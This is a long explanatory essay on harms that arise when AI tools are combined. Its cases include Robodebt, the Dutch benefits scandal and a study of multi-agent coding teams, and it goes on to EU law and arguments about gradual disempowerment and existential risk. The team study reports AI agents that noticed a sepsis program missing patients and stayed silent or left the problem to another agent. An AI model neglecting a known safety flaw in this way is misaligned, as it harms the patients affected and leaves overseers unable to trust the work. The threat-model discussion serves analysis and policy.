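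The government resigned in January 2021. At first it estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents, but by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

This case also does not support the strong claim about composition. One part was discriminatory, and another was a harsh policy that lawmakers, officials and judges each had chances to soften. In 2017 a tax office lawyer warned that the office had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them, but her managers did not follow her advice.

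The damage each part did still depended on how the parts were combined. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but a parent with €500 missing would still have owed €10,000. Under a proportional rule, the biased model would still have discriminated, but many of the people it selected would have owed hundreds of euros instead of thousands. An audit of the model could have found the discrimination without showing that a high score could ruin a family.

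### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. People on unemployment or student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the tax office had yearly figures from their employers. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare department compared the two. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't provide other evidence, software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year.

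Averaging income over a year goes wrong for people with irregular work. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income, and receives benefits of $550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The software averages her pay to $1,000 a fortnight all year. Under a simplified income test that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, someone earning $1,000 would get only $100. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of those 13 fortnights and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

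The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Before Robodebt, welfare officers had often obtained payroll details from employers before they raised a debt. Robodebt required recipients to disprove the software's calculation themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. Some had moved house and never saw the first letter. When recipients did not reply, the scheme averaged their income and used the result to raise a debt.

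When a Federal Court judge approved a class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Government lawyers warned officials in 2014 that the proposed averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to the cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the need to change the law. In 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because such rulings were not normally published, it could keep using averaging in other people's cases. It did not stop relying on averaging alone until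 November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

Robodebt is therefore mainly a case of a defective part that officials kept using. Testing it on the case of one student with irregular work would have exposed the flaw.

But averaging had a reasonable use, so the case is more relevant to composition than it first appears. A large gap between someone's average pay and reported pay is a fair reason to ask for an explanation. If an officer then checks with the employer, the student shows her dates of work and nothing happens to her. Both sets of records could also be accurate for the purposes the agencies collected them for. Averaging became dangerous when the department removed the officer's check and treated the gap as proof. A developer who had assessed averaging only as a way to choose cases for review could have correctly reported that it was useful.

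### What incident records can count

In all three cases, someone warned about the problem while there was still time to prevent much of the harm. This may reflect which cases become famous more than how combined systems usually cause losses. Courts and inquiries look for broken rules and people who ignored advice, so a harm without either is less likely to reach them. A broader collection of cases might be more representative.

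In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm. They mainly wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about such harms, so they compared each incident with the company's filings to the American securities regulator. They also coded whether each harm arose in the AI system's capabilities, in its interaction with people, or in its systemic effects on society.

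| Where the harm arose | Incidents | Share of all incidents | Kind of risk never disclosed in filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of the AI system | 1,107 | 58% | 44% |
| Interaction with people | 472 | 25% | 58% |
| Systemic effects on society | 315 | 17% | 60% |

Seven incidents are not in any of the three groups. A large language model assigned the labels from incident records and the news articles they cited, and gave a quotation and an explanation for each label. A second model independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. The two models' agreement on where the harm arose was good (0.73 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect), but lower than their agreement on the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90).

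In the table, "systemic" describes effects on society, such as lost trust in the news, which one model can cause by itself. The 17 percent figure is therefore not the share of AI harms that come from combining parts, and none of the three labels covers harm that arises between components. A coder might file Irene's lost visit under interaction with people, because managers misread a dashboard, or under capabilities, because the triage score ranked her too low.

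The collection probably also misses many system-level harms. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those from large companies in English-speaking countries. The databases also miss small failures of single models, such as a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody reports, but the person who gets the wrong answer can often see which product gave it. When a loss has causes in several offices, perhaps no one can see that AI was involved.

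Companies seldom supply the missing information. They reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents themselves. For 98 percent of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power, their filings never disclosed the relevant kind of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because such harms affect the public as a whole and so rarely give any one person a claim that would cost the company money.

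The sample also excludes most public agencies. The study started with 9,001 incidents, but 6,771 involved no company registered with the securities regulator. A tax office that builds its own risk model, as the Dutch one did, files no reports to investors. The study links each incident to whoever provided or deployed the whole AI system and leaves out the makers of its components. Including those makers did not change the results about disclosure, but a record without them is less useful for tracing how parts interacted.

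Even a complete list would not show how many people were harmed, because the study counts an ongoing episode as one incident. By that rule, Robodebt, which affected 433,000 people, would count the same as a chatbot that insulted one student. Robodebt's victims had letters stating a sum and a department, which they could show to a lawyer or a journalist. Irene has only a place in a queue, and no reason to suspect that a closed bus route and a missing field affected it.

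## Who is responsible when no one oversees the whole

If Irene learned why she lost her visit and asked the county who was responsible, everyone she might name would have a fairly good defense.

| | Could have | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the notes assistant | Added a field for reasons | Managers would use the records to move home-care hours |
| Developer of the triage score | Counted missed appointments as contacts | A bus route had closed |
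| Caseworker | Told managers about the bus | Managers were reading missed appointments as low demand |
| Managers | Left the hours where they were | Why take-up had fallen |

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands. Many contributors produce an outcome, but none of them has both the knowledge and the control to prevent it.

Responsibility can be causal, moral or legal. People are causally responsible if the outcome would not have happened without what they did. Both developers and the managers meet this test, because Irene would have had her visit if any one of them had acted differently. Moral responsibility also requires that they could reasonably have known better. Legal responsibility is whatever the law makes people answer for, which can include things they are not to blame for. An employer, for example, may have to pay for a delivery driver's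 mistake.

Ignorance is a better excuse for some of these people than for others. The notes assistant's developer would have had to predict what a customer would do with a record. The managers could have discovered the problem by phoning a few residents before they cut a district's care, so they seem more to blame. Officials in the Medicaid, Dutch and Robodebt cases had even less excuse, because they had been warned. But the county had never given anyone the job of finding out how its tools worked together. It held all the relevant facts and could have changed how it used every tool, so much of the blame belongs to the county as an organisation.

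### A remark that becomes a report

Blame is harder to assign when the parts belong to different companies. Neumann and Singh use "cascade" for the process in which components act on one another's outputs, so that effects build up, weaken or cancel out.

In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". Software retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late nights at work, and an AI service from another company judges that he is in crisis. A crisis plan goes to the employer's server, which turns a moment of stress into a formal report, and a language model writes him a supportive reply.

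Neumann and Singh point out that each party can usually see and control only the parts it manages. If a different party ran each part of the chatbot, the division might look like this:

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | His message and the reply | What he types |
| Supplier of the crisis detector | The text it receives and its own verdict | How readily the detector reports a crisis |
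| Developer of the language model | Nothing, because the model runs on the employer's server | Later versions of the model |
| Employer | The messages, the verdict and the report | Which messages the detector receives, and what happens after a verdict |

Suppose 1,000 employees write to the chatbot about stress in a year, and 10 of them are in crisis. The detector catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, or about 50 people. If a flag leads to the offer of a confidential phone call, those 50 can decline. If it leads to a formal report, 50 people who weren't in crisis now have a mental health record with their employer. The supplier knows how often the detector is wrong, and the employer knows what happens to the people the detector flags, so neither can tell whether it is suitable without asking the other.

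The employer still has more control than the example first suggests. Even without understanding how the detector works, the employer could have a counsellor speak to the employee before anyone files a report.

Neumann and Singh also explain why common forms of checking may not reveal the cause. Someone who tests the finished chatbot might notice too many reports without learning which part produced them. Publishing the language model would not help much, since the software around it could stay hidden. AI agents make the problem harder because they can choose their tools while they work, so the chain may differ each time. Neumann and Singh argue that responsibility can become unclear in these ways, but they did not measure how often it does.

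### Teams in which any member could have checked

Groups can also miss dangers for reasons other than limited access. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job either to one AI agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight coders. All nine agents used the same model and shared one workspace, so any of them could run the complete program and any coder could edit it. The researchers tested five Claude models and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

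One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so no program could meet both goals. The other job was to write a news recommender. The most-viewed articles were mostly misinformation, so a safer list would attract fewer readers.

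The table shows how many percentage points the teams' average safety score fell below the single agent's. For the first job, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught, and for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
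| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs missed about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Yet the same model had the smallest gap on the news job. A company could not have predicted how a team would do on one job by testing a single agent, or by testing a team only on the other job.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group do less because someone else might act. Another Claude model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen that it missed patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. Some agents saw the problem and said nothing, or said that another agent should deal with it.

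Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the gap fell to 3.9 points, so these behaviours account for 84 percent of it in a statistical sense. On the news job they account for 16 percent, which could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the gap on the sepsis job but a weak one on the news job.

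Even the 84 percent figure doesn't prove a cause, because the researchers randomly assigned agents to work alone or in teams but didn't control whether the agents tested their work. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

### One agent in charge

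The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. In one arrangement, the project manager put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety and let that coder edit any file. In another, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program before dividing up the work. The table gives the estimated gain over an ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

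| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and document together closed the whole gap on the sepsis job and about two thirds of it on the news job. The lead alone made almost no difference to the news recommender. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help on either job, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis job, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the whole program didn't close the gap either.

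A higher safety score also meant a more expensive sepsis program or a less popular news list. The researchers treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, but a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. They tested only Claude models. Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the study, and two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

These results are some evidence that a group needs one member whose job is to look after the whole system. But the safety lead could read and change every file, and few people who oversee a system built from several companies' products can do that.

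### What European law assigns to whom

The European Union's AI Act assigns most duties system by system. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Providers of high-risk systems have most of the demanding duties, such as managing risks and keeping technical records.

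Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a type of AI agent that is high-risk if it screens job applications but not if it summarises meetings. Providers must also consider misuse they could reasonably foresee.

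According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

If Irene's county were in the EU, its triage score would probably be high-risk, because it helps decide who receives a public service. The notes assistant probably wouldn't be, since its developer sold it for keeping records. The county may have changed the purpose of those records by feeding them into the recommender, and so become the provider of a high-risk system itself. But the managers used only district totals from the dashboard, and moving hours between districts doesn't assess any individual. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that the AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover that decision, even though it contributed to Irene losing her visit.

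The workplace chatbot raises a similar problem. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists emotion recognition at work as a banned use. However, the law defines it as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban probably doesn't cover a detector that reads only written messages.

### The gap for combined systems

Nannini and colleagues point out that it can be unclear how many systems a product contains. An agent that hands work to three specialist agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are also sold separately. The count determines whether the law requires one assessment or several. The county bought its four tools separately, so they would probably count as four systems, and any assessments the law requires would cover each tool separately.

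The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, including how they interact with other AI systems where relevant. Providers must also have written agreements with their component suppliers. But Nannini and colleagues argue that these agreements assume the companies know each other in advance. An agent may find and use an online tool whose operator has no contract with the agent's provider, and the operator then has no duty under the Act to help.

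They also find that no European rule or standard explains how to combine risk assessments when several providers contribute to one result. An international standard on impact assessment covers people who might be affected, directly or indirectly, but gives no method for including those affected by another company's agent further down the chain. Every provider could therefore complete a careful assessment and still leave out people harmed only by the combination.

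### Which duties apply now

Most of the duties that matter for composed systems do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026. The table uses the schedule in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

| From | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
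| August 2026 | Most other rules |
| December 2026 | Additional bans |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Older systems can have even longer to comply. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, says high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030 regardless. A county that connected an old triage score to a new recommender might argue that the score's design hadn't changed. It's unclear whether a regulator would accept this, but the rule gives the county a reason to describe the change as a new connection rather than a new system.

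### Assessments that follow the data

Data protection law already applies, and in some ways it suits composed systems better. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for that use, however many tools it buys. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority confirmed this for AI agents in February 2026. The authority also advised organisations to keep an agent's memories of different activities separate. That separation might have kept Irene's remark about her brother from reaching the rent office.

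Before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, an organisation must assess the impact. In a single assessment, an assessor could trace Irene's words from the recording to the compliance record and then to the recommender, even though different companies made the tools. But an assessor concerned with personal data might reasonably stop at the dashboard, because it shows only totals. They could then find that reasons were missing without discovering that this affected home-care hours.

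The AI Act adds a fundamental-rights assessment, which public bodies will have to carry out before they first use most types of high-risk system, once the high-risk duties begin. It covers how the system fits into the body's own procedures and who could be harmed. For the triage score, a good assessor would ask what happens to people with low scores, and might then learn that the number of visits in each district can change. This comes closer to examining the whole, but the assessment starts from one high-risk system, so an office that joined several lower-risk tools wouldn't have to do it.

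Irene might also sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, makes companies liable for harm from defective software even if they weren't careless. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. That helps with claims about composed systems, but Irene would still have to prove that a particular product was defective and that she suffered damage the law covers, such as an injury, rather than just being placed too far down a queue.

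Singapore has a framework that Nannini and colleagues describe as the first national one made specifically for AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before using it, reduce risk through design, and keep people meaningfully accountable. These measures concern how an organisation uses an agent, so they apply even if no single part would be high-risk under the European rules. But the guidance is voluntary and carries no penalties of its own. The European rules will be easier to enforce once they apply, but they may cover fewer of the connections between parts.

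### Making the integrator answerable

One proposal is to make the integrator, the organisation that joins the parts and puts them to use, responsible for the whole. This would be the county for the county service and the employer for the chatbot. The integrator usually knows which parts are connected and can disconnect them. An injured person could also complain to one organisation without having to work out which of four suppliers was at fault. Aircraft makers already have a similar duty when they seek certification.

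One objection to holding integrators responsible is that they can't see inside the products they buy. A county can't easily find out why a notes assistant sometimes invents a remark, and a small county may have too little bargaining power to demand an answer. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that a person who oversees an AI system can become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. An integrator that can't inspect a product could end up in the same position.

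This objection is stronger for some losses than for others. To prevent Irene's loss, the county needed to know that the compliance record had no field for reasons and that managers used the take-up counts. It could have learned both without seeing any supplier's code. To prevent invented remarks, it would need error rates and technical help from the supplier. A fair rule would therefore make suppliers disclose known limits and cooperate with investigations, and would reduce the integrator's share of the blame when suppliers refuse.

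The other main objection is that suppliers would take less care if someone else had to pay for the harm. Suppose a supplier sells the notes assistant to 50 counties and could spend $20,000 to add a field for recording reasons. Without the field, the 50 counties would each spend $3,000 checking records by hand, or $150,000 in total. Adding it is much cheaper overall, but no single county would pay $20,000 to save $3,000. If only the counties are liable, the supplier may leave the field out unless enough of them ask for it together. The game-theory result that regulating only the firm that adapts a general-purpose AI can backfire suggests a similar danger.

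The law can avoid much of this problem by letting the injured person claim from the integrator, and the integrator recover money from any supplier that contributed to the loss. The supplier then still has a reason to add the field. But recovery works only if the integrator can show what the supplier did wrong, which requires the same records and access as before. Interface contracts would make the supplier's fault easier to show. If the notes assistant's contract required a reason for every missed appointment, the county could show that the supplier had broken it. But if the contract stated that the records didn't include reasons, the county would have little excuse for using them to measure need.

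Some composed systems have no integrator. In the insurance form case, only the cancer survivor connected the chatbot company and the insurer, and it would be absurd to hold the survivor responsible for the result. A public authority could examine both companies' systems together, but it would need the power to do so and a reason to suspect that they were connected.

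## Whether such effects could become catastrophic

A combined system that nobody oversees can do harm for years before anyone stops it. Some researchers worry that if society came to depend on enough of these systems, people could lose the ability to stop them. The worst outcomes would be existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers.

Every system in the argument could be useful, and none has to be hostile. The argument has roughly five steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

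| Step | Evidence or conjecture |
|---|---|
| 1. People adopt useful AI systems widely and come to rely on them | Evidence: hospitals, insurers, employers and benefit offices already use them |
| 2. The systems interact and cause harm that none would cause alone | Evidence for limited harms, from proofs, experiments and simulations |
| 3. The harm builds up faster than people repair it | Mostly conjecture: some feedback loops do grow, but that doesn't show that a whole society can't keep up |
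| 4. Harm in one area, such as the economy, weakens others that might have corrected it, such as politics | Historical evidence that this can happen, but conjecture about AI |
| 5. People permanently lose the means to recover | Conjecture |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) emphasises that evidence for one step doesn't establish the next. It gives no probabilities, but invented ones show how much the danger depends on the later steps. If steps 3, 4 and 5 each had a 50 percent chance of following from the step before, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. At 10 percent each, it would be 0.1 percent. Even if two people agreed about the first two steps, their estimates of the danger could differ by a factor of more than 100.

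### Damage that outpaces repair

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, one extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster, for example by seizing the world's resources because someone told it to make as many paperclips as possible. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually make society less able to cope, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

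Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust one another enough to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

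Harms that keep arriving don't have to add up to a catastrophe, as a simple invented model shows. Each year, new harms add 1 point of damage to a society's institutions, on an arbitrary scale, and people repair 25 percent of the existing damage. Damage then settles at 4 points, where the yearly repair equals the damage added.

Now suppose that damage also makes people worse at repair, and each point lowers the repair rate by 1 percentage point. The yearly change in damage is

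1 − (0.25 − 0.01 × D) × D

| Damage | Repaired in a year | Added in a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 1 | Damage rises slightly |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1 | Damage stays the same |
| 12 | 1.56 | 1 | Damage falls |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 | Damage stays the same |
| 22 | 0.66 | 1 | Damage rises and keeps rising |

Damage that starts low settles at 5. A shock that raises it to 12 does no lasting harm, but one that raises it to 22 starts a self-reinforcing decline. If new harms add 2 points a year instead of 1, damage keeps rising even without a shock.

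The accumulative hypothesis depends on whether AI harms the institutions that correct mistakes, such as courts, newspapers and elections. If those institutions kept correcting mistakes as quickly as before while the harms increased, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh proposes simulations and early-warning measures to investigate this, but doesn't carry them out.

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected. She cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but economies recovered, so it isn't evidence that the harm can be permanent.

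The story is also only partly about useful tools. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as normal technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on people who mean harm, such as cyberattackers.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without an attacker. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI did most of this work, that need would disappear, and people would have less money and leverage to defend their votes.

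This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments compete in a similar way. Some remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would rely on the government's payments and it would no longer need their taxes.

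In the milder version, people are richer than they are today but have little influence over the economy or the state. In the severe version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments rely largely on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such governments are freer to ignore their citizens. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so this kind of income doesn't by itself determine whether a government ignores its citizens, although Norway also still taxes its workers.

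The argument requires AI to replace people in nearly all work, whereas earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others. People must also lose their political power as a result of losing their economic value, despite constitutions and property rights. Both conditions can be tested. Workers have received about 60 percent of American national output for over a century. If that share held steady while AI took over more tasks, that would be evidence against the first condition. If the share fell sharply but governments stayed as responsive to voters as before, that would be evidence against the second. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how well democratic processes still influence outcomes.

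*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes how the process might start inside an institution. Once software allocates resources quickly, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, so managers remove it. Staff then lose the ability to challenge the software's decisions. This is conjecture about much more capable AI. The county could still test for a small version of the effect by asking caseworkers each year to rank ten applicants without the triage score and checking whether their rankings get worse.

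*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI did all the work, wages would vanish, but the income would go to the people who owned the AI. Leaders of the main governments and AI companies would have AI advisers to warn them of the danger, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay therefore expects extreme inequality of power rather than the disempowerment of all humans. It guesses that disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if developers learn to make AI do what people intend. It also argues that handing decisions to such AI could be good for people, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

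In a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors answers that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, they might not solve collective action problems. For example, a perfect adviser would have told each of the two clinics to buy an AI scribe, and both clinics would still have ended up poorer. This answer is stronger for thousands of competing companies than for a few heads of government, who deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a broken promise.

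### Fewer people who can refuse

Some people might deliberately use combined systems to take power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. But when a ruler or company uses a combined system to control others, the system is doing what its owner wants, so the harm to everyone else isn't a side effect.

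Suppose a governor wants to cut off benefits for 10,000 people who attended protests. If caseworkers handle the files by hand, 100 of them must each identify and close 100 cases. If 30 refuse, 3,000 people keep their benefits, and those caseworkers can tell journalists what they saw. But if the state has linked benefit records to phone locations and its software closes cases automatically, a few technicians can do the job, and the governor can choose ones who won't refuse.

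This plan depends on both tools. The governor needs the linked data to get a list of protesters and the automatic decisions to act on that list without caseworkers. Either tool could have a good purpose, such as finding people after a flood or paying claims faster.

There is evidence that both tools can weaken checks. ELITE, the deportation app, uses addresses from health agencies, and Robodebt raised debts without the checks that welfare officers used to make. Krupiy (2024), in *How the Electric Toothbrush, Search Engine, Smartphone, Social Media and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that everyday devices and services strengthen one another's effects, because what people do online can feed into decisions about them. In Krupiy's view, this makes the power of companies hard to separate from that of governments, and the EU's AI Act doesn't address such interactions.

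The idea that a small group could use these tools to hold power permanently is conjecture. Automation also gives new people, such as engineers and suppliers, the ability to refuse, and it doesn't remove judges. In the Medicaid case, 22 states and a federal court limited what immigration officers could receive. The argument would be weaker if automated agencies still needed as many people's cooperation as before. Researchers could check this by counting the people who can block a decision before and after an agency automates it.

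The line between deliberate and unintended concentration of power isn't always clear. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* notes that the owners of AI could end up with nearly all the power by letting competition proceed, without planning to seize it.

### Whether people could still stop it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and criticises them for imagining societies that barely resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. Institutions also differ between the United States, China and the European Union, so the same decline is less likely to happen everywhere.

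This criticism is somewhat unfair, because Kasirzadeh's account allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but think AI-assisted policing could suppress it. Jedlička also accepts that some paths could end in disempowerment, and that machine-breaking often had only short-lived direct effects. The criticism is a good reason to expect conflict and reversals, but it doesn't show who would win.

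Institutions do correct themselves, though often late. Robodebt continued for years after the first legal warning, but the government eventually refunded the money, so much of the financial harm was reversible. That correction depended on courts and public officials, however, and their independence might not survive the changes Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Narayanan and Kapoor think systemic harms from AI, including concentrated power, are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. They expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and to shut down and redesign one that misbehaves. These safeguards work best when people can see which system is at fault. In Irene's case, all four tools passed their tests, so a manager might not know what to disconnect.

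Disconnecting a tool may not undo its effects. Immigration officials could stop using the Medicaid file, but they couldn't be sure they had found every copy. An office that switches off its triage score needs staff who still know how to assess applicants without it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning preparation that helps society deal with developments nobody predicted. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

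Competing systems might also limit one another. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that AIs in China and America are unlikely to collude, and that rich people seldom collude across borders. He observes that a lone person would be helpless if all of society united against him, but that this hardly ever happens. He therefore thinks lasting checks and balances are much more likely than human disempowerment.

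This is a strong reply to the fear of a worldwide conspiracy of machines, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs no collusion. They think competition itself displaces people. Whether competition protects people depends on what the competitors need from them. Firms that need people as customers have a reason to treat them well, but firms that mainly sell to other automated firms may not.

### Present systems and future catastrophes

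Kroll and colleagues object to treating AI itself, or technology nobody has built yet, as the source of danger. They think this can distract from the harm that arises when the parts of real systems interact. They also complain that people worried about existential risk have settled on a narrow set of technical fixes and ignored what safety engineers already know about organisations.

The second complaint hardly applies to Kasirzadeh or to Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that making individual AI systems behave well isn't enough. The first is partly a factual claim about attention. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break a common version of it into separate claims, one of which is that talk of catastrophe increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no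 evidence that such talk caused the increase and think the success of ChatGPT explains it better. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This is evidence that such stories don't distract individuals from current harms. It doesn't show whether governments and funders, who have limited money and staff, neglect those harms.

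One answer to Kroll and colleagues is that the same analysis can serve both concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present harms from AI could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh goes further and considers it a mistake to study social and existential risks separately, since one may grow into the other. If the county recorded who can overrule its triage score, how often they do so and whether residents can appeal, the records could help people like Irene now and would also show whether people were losing influence over the office.

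The two concerns can still require opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain an uncontrollable system, but would also concentrate power. Making it widely available would spread power, but could release a system nobody can control. They expect greater transparency to help in either case.

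## How to assess a composed system

Transparency helps only if someone knows what to look for. Each of the county's four tools had passed a component-level assessment, a test of that tool against its own purpose. A system-level assessment, still uncommon in AI, is a search for ways that the joined tools, the people who use them and the setting could lead to losses. Premise 2, that the assessment of each component captured the effects that matter, is false whenever an important effect appears only in the whole system.

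*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes a model that researchers at a Dutch hospital are developing to warn doctors when a premature baby may have sepsis. Even if the model did well in a test of accuracy or fairness, a baby could die because a doctor misread an alert or trusted it too much.

Testing the model harder doesn't close this gap, and it may not even establish what the model can do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that failing to make a model misbehave doesn't show that it can't. Some traditional safety methods also fall short. Fault trees, for example, trace an accident back to the parts that failed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) decides against using them because hazards can arise when no part has failed, as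 in the case of Irene's lost visit.

### Losses and hazards

One way to assess a composed system is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas describe in their handbook. Analysts list losses and hazards, map who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why someone might take them. They can do this on paper before anyone connects the tools.

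For the county service, the analysts might start with three losses:

- **L1:** A resident who qualifies for care goes without it.
- **L2:** A resident loses money she is entitled to.
- **L3:** Something a resident said in confidence reaches people she didn't mean to tell.

They then list the states of the system that could lead to these losses.

| Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| **H1:** The county's records understate a resident's need | L1 |
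| **H2:** A district's share of home-care visits is smaller than its share of need | L1 |
| **H3:** Rent officers can read notes that caseworkers made to arrange care | L2, L3 |

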